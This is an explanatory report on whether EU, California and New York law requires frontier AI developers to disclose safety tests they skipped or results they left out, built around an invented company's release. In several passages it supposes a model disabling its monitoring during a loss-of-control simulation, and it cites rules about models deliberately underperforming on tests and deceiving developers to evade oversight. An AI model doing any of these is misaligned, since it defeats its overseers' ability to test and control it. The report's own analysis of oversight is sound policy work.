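# Legal duties to report which safety tests were run or skipped on frontier AI models

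## The three laws and the kinds of reporting duty

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Three laws require their developers to report on safety: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The first two already apply, and the third takes effect on 1 January 2027. They differ in which developers they cover and who can read the reports. An important question for each law is whether developers must disclose only the tests they ran or also the ones they skipped.

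### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation, or model evaluation, assesses risk by testing what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Many evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In red teaming, testers attack the model to try to bypass its safeguards. A human uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search. Developers usually publish the results in a system card or model card when they release the model.

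A test score means little unless the reader knows how the test was run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its checklist covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the methods evaluators used to draw out the model's full ability. A model that refuses to answer scores low on questions it could have answered, so reporting only results with safeguards on understates how dangerous the model would be if someone got round them. A test's name can also mislead if the developer has changed the test. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory protocols, into open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who knew only the published version would have misread the score if OpenAI had not mentioned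 the change.

A developer can leave a whole risk area, a model version or a condition such as "safeguards off" untested, and a list of passed tests does not show the gap. Passing a biology test is no evidence about cyberattack risk, and a reader who sees ten passes cannot tell whether the developer ran ten tests or fifteen. Selective reporting also distorts the published results. Suppose a model is above a danger threshold, but the test is noisy enough that one run in five scores below it. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score has about a two-in-three chance of publishing a reassuring number (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67) without stating anything false.

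Outsiders can seldom fill the gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. The collection covers AI benchmarks of all kinds, so it is indirect evidence about safety tests. Independent results are probably even rarer for safety tests, because developers often build them privately and document them in little detail.

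Developers also have a motive to disclose selectively. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats selective disclosure as a weakness of any system that relies on companies to describe their own products. McCaslin and colleagues point to Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. These cases from other industries do not show that AI developers have done the same. McCaslin and colleagues do cite AI companies that tried several variants of a model to get a good score on general capability benchmarks, but they say only that similar concerns might arise in safety testing in future.

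Developers can also have good reasons to leave details out. Details of a bioweapons test could help malicious readers, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent third party, which then vouches for them in the published report. Even a complete list of tests would not settle whether a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some failures of AI agents may appear only in real use, where testing before release cannot catch them.

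### Whom the laws cover, and since when

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It places duties on "providers" of general-purpose models, broadly the companies that develop them and put them on the EU market. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, providers have documentation and copyright duties for models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations. Above 10^25, the law currently presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The provider must then also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider that follows the EU's code of practice sends its safety report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The public gets a summary at most, and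 only in some cases. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, the Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce them, and models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, but did not change the date for general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed enforcement would start on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

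California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's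 explainer, *California's SB 53*, applies this requirement to all frontier developers, but the statute does not. A company with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and publish a lawful report that doesn't mention safety tests. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or escape from human control. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) confidential summaries about the risks of using models inside the company.

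Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that the legislature first passed covered developers based on how much they spent on computing power. The amendment replaced that test with California's thresholds, so descriptions of RAISE from 2025 are mostly out of date. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes as bill S. 8828, also follows California's law on the public transparency report. The confidential summaries on internal use go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS). The law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the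 state's accredited universities. It does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's published code, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists 1 January 2027 as the effective date for the whole article. Large developers must register with the DFS office by that day, and registration was already open in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

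The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the AI Act's safety duties but under neither state law. The EU can also designate smaller models individually. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the European rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current US state law. For example, providers must assess the risk of large-scale manipulation of the public under the EU's code, but neither state lists it as a catastrophic risk. A developer that skipped a manipulation test would therefore have more to explain to EU regulators than to those in either state.

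### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models but gives little detail on how. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which is for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, covers evaluations and the Model Report, the safety report that goes to the AI Office.

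Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, which CSET calls a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code more modestly, as an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance that brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code's reporting rules don't bind such a company as such, though CSET expects them to signal the rigour that regulators will look for.

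In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the maker of Grok, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In August 2025 the Commission had announced some 26 signatories, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews, so the list has become a little shorter. It does not break the full signatories down by chapter, and companies with no systemic-risk model, and no plans for one, may choose whether to sign the safety chapter. The number of companies with real duties under that chapter is therefore well below 22. Still, it includes the makers of all four models that CSET named in 2025 as examples of the systemic-risk class: GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list. Neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek,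 Alibaba and Moonshot. (The code with more than 180 signatories that appeared in the news in the summer of 2026 is a different one, about the Act's transparency requirements for AI systems.)

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

"Developers must report their safety tests" can mean several things. An invented company, Larkfield, makes the differences easier to see.

Larkfield's published safety framework promises tests in four risk areas before every release: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For its new model, it completes all but the loss-of-control test, which would have let the model work for several days in a simulated company network while evaluators watched for attempts to switch off the monitoring. The simulation is not ready by launch day, and Larkfield releases the model anyway. Larkfield has also run the cyberattack test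 twice, and the model scored above the company's alarm level with safeguards off and below it with safeguards on. The system card has a section on each of the three completed areas, but gives only the cyberattack score with safeguards on.

If the law imposes *a duty to run a test*, that is the duty Larkfield has most clearly failed. The law or the company's own framework might set the required tests. If the framework sets them, the company can shrink its duty by promising less next time. A duty to test does not by itself require the company to report anything to outsiders.

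Larkfield's card arguably meets *a duty to report the tests that were run*, since it covers all three areas tested and contains nothing false. But a reader would have to check the framework to learn that a fourth area was meant to be tested.

*A duty to report all results* goes further and would require Larkfield to include the first cyberattack score in its card. Companies' voluntary promises tend to stop short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to share publicly "information about" a model's capabilities and "relevant evaluations". Larkfield could keep that promise without changing its card, because it would decide what is relevant and how much information is enough. Even a duty to report every result would not cover the loss-of-control test, because nobody ran it and there is no result to report.

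*A duty to explain a test that was not run* is the only one of the four that requires a company to disclose the omission itself. Larkfield would have to write that it had planned a loss-of-control test, that it released the model without one, and why. The reason matters because "our simulation was not ready" is more worrying than "we tested a nearly identical model last month". A law can impose this duty without requiring the test at all, on the principle of "comply or explain". But it needs a baseline, because nobody can list every test that a company did not run. The baseline could be a list in the law, the company's own promises or the custom of the industry, and the choice affects what the company must explain. If Larkfield had promised to test only three areas, it would have nothing to explain under a rule based on promises, but a good deal to explain under one based on what its competitors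 normally test.

Each of the three duties can also require reporting to the public, to a regulator or to both. Larkfield might send a regulator a frank account of the missing test and still publish a system card with three sections.

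## The EU Code of Practice on evaluations run and not run

A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice must test its model for four named risks and send the AI Office all the results that bear on them. It must also explain certain omissions, such as the lack of an outside tester. But neither the Code nor the AI Act requires a company to list evaluations it planned and then dropped. The legal texts alone cannot show whether companies comply, or how strictly the AI Office will interpret a vague word like "relevant".

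### What the AI Act itself requires

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red teaming. The article does not name any particular test or risk area. Recital 114, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, adds that providers should perform the "necessary" evaluations, in particular before they first put the model on the market.

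The duty to keep records comes from Article 53. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers to draw up technical documentation for each model, covering the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", and to keep it up to date. They must give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

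Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation. For a model with systemic risk, these include a detailed description of the "evaluation strategies, including evaluation results", with the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The word "strategies" gives a regulator the strongest basis in the binding text for asking about skipped tests. Larkfield, the invented company that promised tests in four risk areas and released its model after three, had a strategy that included a loss-of-control test. An honest description would mention that test, and a reader would notice that it had no result. But the annex does not require a provider to describe its strategy as it stood before testing began, so Larkfield could write the description after the release and include only the three tests it ran. Article 53 lets the Commission amend the annex in light of technological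 developments, so the Commission could perhaps close this gap without a new law.

### What the Code adds to the Act

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands these few sentences into a 40-page Safety and Security chapter. Its Transparency chapter, which the European Commission published at the same time, covers the general part of Annex XI, which includes matters such as a model's architecture and training data.

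Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. *Article 55* reserves the "presumption of conformity" for companies that meet a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard). The Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This may matter little in practice, because the European Commission promises Signatories in its questions and answers about the Code that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code.

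The Commission also states there that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. That is hard to reconcile with the Model Report, which Signatories send to the AI Office without being asked. The Act does not specify that the alternative means of compliance used by non-signatories, such as Meta, must include a safety report at launch. The Code may still affect these companies. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in its October 2026 report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that the Code informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives that non-signatories propose.

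### Which evaluations a Signatory must run

The Code has no list of compulsory tests. It has a list of compulsory risks, in Appendix 1.4, and every Signatory must treat these four as systemic risks of its model:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier for malicious people to develop.
- *Loss of control*: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
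- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must then analyse each risk they have identified, and Measure 3.2 requires this analysis to include model evaluations. Background research and estimates of the likely harm are separate parts of the analysis, so they cannot replace testing. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the four risks as ones companies must manage by default.

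If Larkfield has signed the Code and its new model is above the systemic-risk threshold, it breached Measure 3.2 by releasing the model without any evaluation of loss of control. This would be a breach even if Larkfield's own framework had promised only three tests, because a company cannot shorten the Code's list. The framework is also too narrow because it promises tests on chemical and biological weapons but omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Code includes in the same category.

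Companies have more discretion over other risks. They must consider dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. But each company decides which of these are systemic risks of its model, and it only has to evaluate the model for those.

Measure 3.2 also lets the company choose its methods. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art" and suited to the model and the risk, with some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The measure lists benchmarks, red teaming, human uplift studies and simulations only as examples. If Larkfield had replaced its multi-day simulation with an afternoon of scripted scenarios, it would still have evaluated the model for loss of control, and the dispute would be about whether that evaluation was good enough.

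Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be accurate within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The company must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. It must also give the model the tools it would have in real use. If the case for release depends on safeguards, evaluators must test whether those safeguards hold up under attack. The evaluation team needs suitable expertise, a budget that allows repeat runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods.

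Signatories can omit some tests without breaching the Code. They must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, but they may reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". They may also do less testing on "similarly safe or safer" models, which they judge no riskier than a model already assessed. The company must justify using this category in the Model Report, so the AI Office at least learns that the company has used it.

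### What goes into the Model Report

The Model Report must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The company may remove material only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report at once and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. The interim report must give the reasons for releasing the model and describe any major changes in the wider risks, but it need not include evaluation results. The AI Office could therefore have the company's conclusion three weeks before it sees the evaluation results that support it.

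Measure 7.3 requires the full report to include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" that stem from the model. The company must describe the tasks in these evaluations, how it ran and scored them, and how it drew out the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human performance.

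This duty covers Larkfield's cyberattack scores. Its public system card gave only the score with safeguards on, but the Model Report would also have to give the higher score with safeguards off. Measure 7.3 also requires a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. Under the Code's glossary, "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards.

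The company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can check whether the company has interpreted the score correctly. A low score might come from a model that could not do the task, a model that refused, or a fault in the test software, and the samples can show which. Because the samples are random, the company cannot pick flattering ones. But if the company attaches only five, a fault that affects one output in ten has a 59% chance of appearing in none of them (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The AI Office may ask for more samples, and the company must include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it was not randomly selected.

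The report must also describe the access and resources that evaluators had. This can reveal rushed work, since the report would have to show that a team had three days for a task that normally takes 20. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail to the extent their size makes necessary, and the Code's principle of proportionality allows less detail where the risk is lower.

### How far "relevant" lets a company leave results out

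The glossary does not define "relevant", and the phrase in Measure 7.3 can be read two ways. If "relevant" describes the evaluations, a company must report every result from any evaluation that bears on a systemic risk. If it describes the results, the company may report only the scores it considers informative from each evaluation. The rule on samples supports the first, stricter reading because it refers to "each relevant model evaluation", where "relevant" describes the whole evaluation. The duty to compare scores across versions and settings also supports this reading, since a company that reported one score per test would have nothing to compare.

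Under either reading, the measure prohibits the most blatant selective reporting. A company that ran a noisy test five times and reported only the lowest score would breach it, because the other four scores show how unreliable the lowest one is. The measure also does not include a phrase such as "in the Signatory's view", so although the company first decides what is relevant, the AI Office can disagree.

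The purpose of the Code also favours a broad reading. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk, sets out the usual way to interpret EU law, which starts with the ordinary meaning of the words and then considers the surrounding text and the rule's purpose. The report also applies *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. The duty to report "all results" would have very little effect if a company could call a worrying score irrelevant because it disagreed with the score. Proportionality supports a somewhat narrower reading, but it concerns the level of detail and does not obviously allow a company to withhold bad results.

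A company has more discretion when it decides that a whole evaluation was irrelevant. Some cases are easy, such as a test of whether the model gives correct tax advice. The decision is harder when the company found a software fault in the test, ran it on an early version that later training changed a good deal, or tested for a risk outside the compulsory four and then concluded that the risk was not systemic. All of these can be good reasons to leave an evaluation out. But people look harder for faults in a test when they dislike the score, and the AI Office would not learn from the Model Report that the discarded test had existed.

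Critics of the Code have focused on this discretion. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the Code names the stages at which companies must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. In one of its examples, OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do and counted the model's occasional refusals as successes, assuming it was able but unwilling. That scoring choice, which OpenAI partly disclosed, risks overstating the danger. A company that counted refusals as failures could report every result and still make its model look much less capable. Measure 7.3 would require the company to describe its scoring rule, but not to justify it in the report.

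GovAI finds that the Code and the Act leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that results are hard to compare between companies. GovAI also finds that evaluations have largely focused on the standard public release, with less consistent attention to other settings, such as trusted access programmes for selected users. If those users get a version with fewer safeguards, the glossary's broad definition of "model" should bring that version within the assessment. But a company that never tested it has no result to report, so the question of whether a result is "relevant" does not arise.

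### When a company must explain an absence

The Code's clearest duty to explain an omission applies to external testing. Appendix 3.5 requires Signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own teams. If none took part, Measure 7.4 requires the Signatory to justify this in the Model Report on one of only two grounds: the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, or the Signatory looked for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. To rely on the second ground, it must have started the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. In that case, it must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

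This comply-or-explain rule has a weak point. Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluation "with regards to the systemic risk", which suggests a separate duty for each risk, but Measure 7.4 requires a justification only if *no* external evaluator was involved. Read literally, Measure 7.4 would let Larkfield hire an outside biology laboratory but no external evaluator for cyberattacks or manipulation, without explaining why. The AI Office could answer that the justification has to match the duty and so must also cover each risk separately. That seems the better reading, though the text does not require it.

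Whether a company can truthfully claim that it found no suitable evaluator also depends on who counts as qualified. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Clear criteria would make the company's claim easier to check, but very strict ones would make it true more often because fewer evaluators would qualify.

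Measure 7.4 also requires the company to include any available reports from the evaluators, within the limits of existing confidentiality duties. Readers can learn of omissions from these reports, because an evaluator may write that it lacked the time or access to run a particular test.

Measure 1.3 contains a wider duty to record failures. Signatories must assess their own safety framework, and the assessment must include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". Larkfield promised a loss-of-control test and did not run it, so it would have to record that the simulation was not ready. The assessment is due every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence to the framework "has been or will be materially undermined". Releasing a model without a promised test arguably meets that condition, so Larkfield might have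 to carry out the assessment straight away.

However, no measure requires the company to send this assessment to the AI Office. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office the framework and any updates, unredacted, within five business days, but the measure does not mention the assessment. Larkfield's admission could stay in its own files. Part of it might be disclosed if the assessment led Larkfield to change the framework, because every update needs a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A short entry about "revised arrangements for loss-of-control testing" might satisfy that requirement without revealing that a model was already on sale untested.

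The record's usefulness also depends on how specific the company's framework is. The Code requires a "high-level description" of a company's processes for assessing risk, with more detail on some points, such as when it will run lighter checks during development. If Larkfield's framework had promised only "appropriate evaluations" for loss of control, replacing the long simulation with a short one would not be non-adherence, and the company would have nothing to record.

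### Whether the AI Office could find the other gaps

The measures on Model Reports do not require a Signatory to list the evaluations it planned, started or abandoned. Elsewhere, the chapter does require Signatories to flag gaps. A Signatory that departs from one of the listed security measures, such as a protection against the theft of its model, must justify its alternative in the Model Report. A Signatory that lacks some of the required information about a serious incident must say so in its incident report. A lawyer for a Signatory could reasonably argue that Samwald and colleagues would have written a similar rule for dropped evaluations if they had wanted one.

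There is a reasonable argument, though, that the Code already requires companies to disclose an omitted test when the omission materially changes what the other results mean. Measure 7.3 requires a description of the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them", followed by a list of specific items introduced by "including", which the glossary defines as the start of a minimum, non-exhaustive list. Suppose that Larkfield had run the short scripted test and cancelled the simulation because early runs kept ending with the model disabling the monitoring. The cancellation would plainly be relevant to understanding the short test's reassuring result, even though no item on the list mentions cancelled tests. The argument is weaker for a test that a company dropped for lack of time, before it produced any results.

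A defender of the Code could also say that a list of dropped tests is unnecessary because Measures 7.2, 7.3 and 10.1 expose most gaps in testing. Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, which must allow for weaknesses in the testing. The company must also set out foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Measure 7.3 requires the results and risk estimates that support the case. Under Measure 10.1, the company must keep a detailed description of the evaluations it conducted under the chapter, with their results, for at least ten years after release. It must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment. The AI Office can request both records.

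This is persuasive for large gaps. Larkfield would have to explain why the risk of losing control of its model was acceptable without a test result to cite, and any competent reader would notice the omission. Larkfield could argue instead, for instance, that its previous model had behaved well, but the AI Office would recognize that this was not a test result and could ask for evidence.

The duty to describe evaluations in Measure 10.1 is not limited to "relevant" ones, so a cyberattack test that Larkfield ran but left out of the Model Report should still be in its files. The company could argue that the test was general research and not conducted under the chapter, but that would be hard to defend for a test of one of the four compulsory risks.

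The argument is much weaker for a gap within a risk area. Suppose that Larkfield planned four tests of loss of control, completed three and cancelled the longest. The Model Report would look complete, with three sets of properly described results and a justification that rested on them. The record of evaluations conducted would omit the fourth test because nobody conducted it. The cancellation could appear only in the record of key decisions, and Larkfield would decide whether it had been a key decision or a routine change of schedule. The Code also lets companies wait to compile these records until the AI Office asks for them, so Larkfield might not write down why it cancelled the test until months later.

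Martino Lena says that the decision about when to stop testing shapes a model's safety profile, and that companies need not disclose it as a decision. Measure 10.1 narrows that gap, since a decision to stop early could well count as a key decision. But the measure helps only if the AI Office asks, and the Model Report may give the Office no reason to ask. Mätzler reported that the Office has begun to send formal requests for information. It could avoid most of this problem, without any change to the Code, by asking every company a standard question about which planned tests it did not complete.

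### What the public sees

The Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. It does not require them to publish a similar summary of their safety evaluations, and confidentiality rules cover the documents that the AI Office obtains under Articles 53 and 55.

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as something companies "must" do, omitting the condition. The Code does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement. The measure expressly excuses companies from publishing a summary for a similarly safe or safer model. That exception would have little point if they seldom had to publish one for other models,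 so there is some reason to think that publication should be normal for those.

A published summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. It need not list its evaluations, give scores or repeat its explanation for having no outside tester. Larkfield might write that it had assessed all four risks and found them acceptable with safeguards in place. Readers would not learn about the higher cyberattack score or the missing simulation, although the AI Office should have the score and be able to see that there was no loss-of-control result.

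Outsiders may be able to run some of the missing tests. Measure 3.5 requires Signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator with this access could run a loss-of-control simulation on Larkfield's model and publish the result. But Larkfield would set the criteria for choosing evaluators, the test would happen only after the model's release, and nobody would have to tell the evaluator which test was missing.

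## The text of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Neither state law requires a developer to disclose the safety tests it skipped. Both require the largest developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under their own safety frameworks, and New York copied California's list of summaries almost word for word. A skipped test can still become known indirectly, because a large developer must follow its framework, must not mislead the public about risk, and must explain its redactions. How well this works depends mostly on how specific the framework is. New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements by rule, a power SB 53 does not give to any California agency.

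### Seven facts and four summaries

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives the full text of California's reporting duties. Subdivision (c) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its supported languages, its output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items is about testing, and smaller frontier developers don't have to include anything else.

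A large frontier developer must also include summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model "conducted pursuant to" its own framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model.

The word "conducted" limits the first item to assessments that happened, and the second covers only the results of "those assessments". The fourth covers steps taken, so a developer need not mention steps it failed to take. The item on third parties comes closest to requiring a developer to disclose what it didn't do. The "extent" of their involvement can be zero, so a developer that used no outside evaluators should have to say so. But it need not give a reason, whereas the EU's Code accepts only two reasons for not using them.

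The statute does not define "assessment" or "summary". An assessment of cyberattack risk might consist of one test or thirty, and a summary could give the overall conclusion without naming any of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the legislature's own staff, supports this loose reading. It describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that does not prescribe "any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Courts often use a committee analysis as evidence of what legislators meant, although it is not law.

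The phrase "conducted pursuant to" also gives the developer some control over what it must report. If its researchers improvise a test that the framework does not provide for, such as whether the model can copy itself to another computer, the developer can argue that it need not summarise the result. A narrow framework can therefore reduce both how much the developer tests and how much it reports.

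The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the report further. Larkfield, the invented developer, promised tests in four areas, but one of them, harmful manipulation, is not on California's list. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so a test of how well the model helps a human hacker may also fall outside the definition. The loss-of-control test that Larkfield skipped is clearly within it, because the list includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

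The full act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), includes a finding that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" and an instruction to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The Attorney General could cite both to argue that if a framework promises assessments in four areas, a proper summary has to account for all four. That argument is weak, since courts usually use such an instruction to choose between plausible readings, and "conducted" is hard to read as covering an assessment that nobody conducted. Under subdivision (c), developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures. A developer could cite this to argue that a complete list of tests is voluntary.

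The report is due by launch, and no clause requires an update when more results come in, so tests that finish later can be left out. If Larkfield finished its loss-of-control simulation three weeks after launch and saw the model switch off its monitoring, it would not have to revise the report or file an incident report. The statute treats a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring as a possible "critical safety incident", but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

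### The duty to follow one's own framework

Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. Several are about testing: how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews assessments before deciding to deploy a model, and uses third parties. The section does not directly require anyone to run a test. The developer decides what to promise on each topic, and those promises become legally binding.

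If Larkfield is a large frontier developer and its framework promises to complete tests in all four areas before every release, it violated the statute by releasing the model without the loss-of-control test. It does not have to report the violation to anyone. However, the framework and the system card are public, so a journalist or a rival could compare them and notice that the card has no section on loss of control. This is an advantage over the European system, in which the AI Office may be the only outsider that sees the full versions of both documents. The comparison would not show whether Larkfield cancelled the test or ran it and left out a bad result.

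If Larkfield's framework instead promised only "appropriate evaluations of catastrophic risks before release", the same three sections in the system card would give an outsider no grounds to object. To prove a violation, the Attorney General would have to show that running only three tests was not "appropriate", and Larkfield could reply that it had judged the fourth unnecessary for this model. The Attorney General might do better to challenge the framework itself, because failing to publish a compliant framework is a separate violation. A framework that does not describe the company's approach to thresholds, for example, is not compliant. But the statute only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and a few general paragraphs might be enough.

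Larkfield could also change a specific framework to avoid breaching it. Under subdivision (b), a developer that makes a material modification must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The day before launch, Larkfield might drop its promise to run a loss-of-control test, then release the model and publish the change four weeks later. It would argue that it complied with the framework in force on launch day. The Attorney General could answer that the statute binds a developer to the framework it has published, so a change has no effect until the public can read it. The text does not settle which reading is correct, though the second fits a transparency law better.

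SB 53's requirement that developers justify changes to their frameworks is the closest the law comes to making them explain a dropped test. But the requirement does not cover a developer that leaves a test in its framework and skips it for one model. The statute also sets no standard for a good justification. Larkfield could write that its simulation was not ready, or that it had adopted "a more flexible approach to agentic risks".

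The duty to comply may also not cover promises that go beyond catastrophic risk, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. If Larkfield had skipped its manipulation test instead, it could argue that its promise to run that test was voluntary and outside the duty.

### The ban on misleading statements

Subdivision (e) bans "materially false or misleading" statements by any frontier developer about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. It also bans such statements by large frontier developers about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. On its face, the ban covers blog posts, interviews and letters to legislators as well as the transparency report. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

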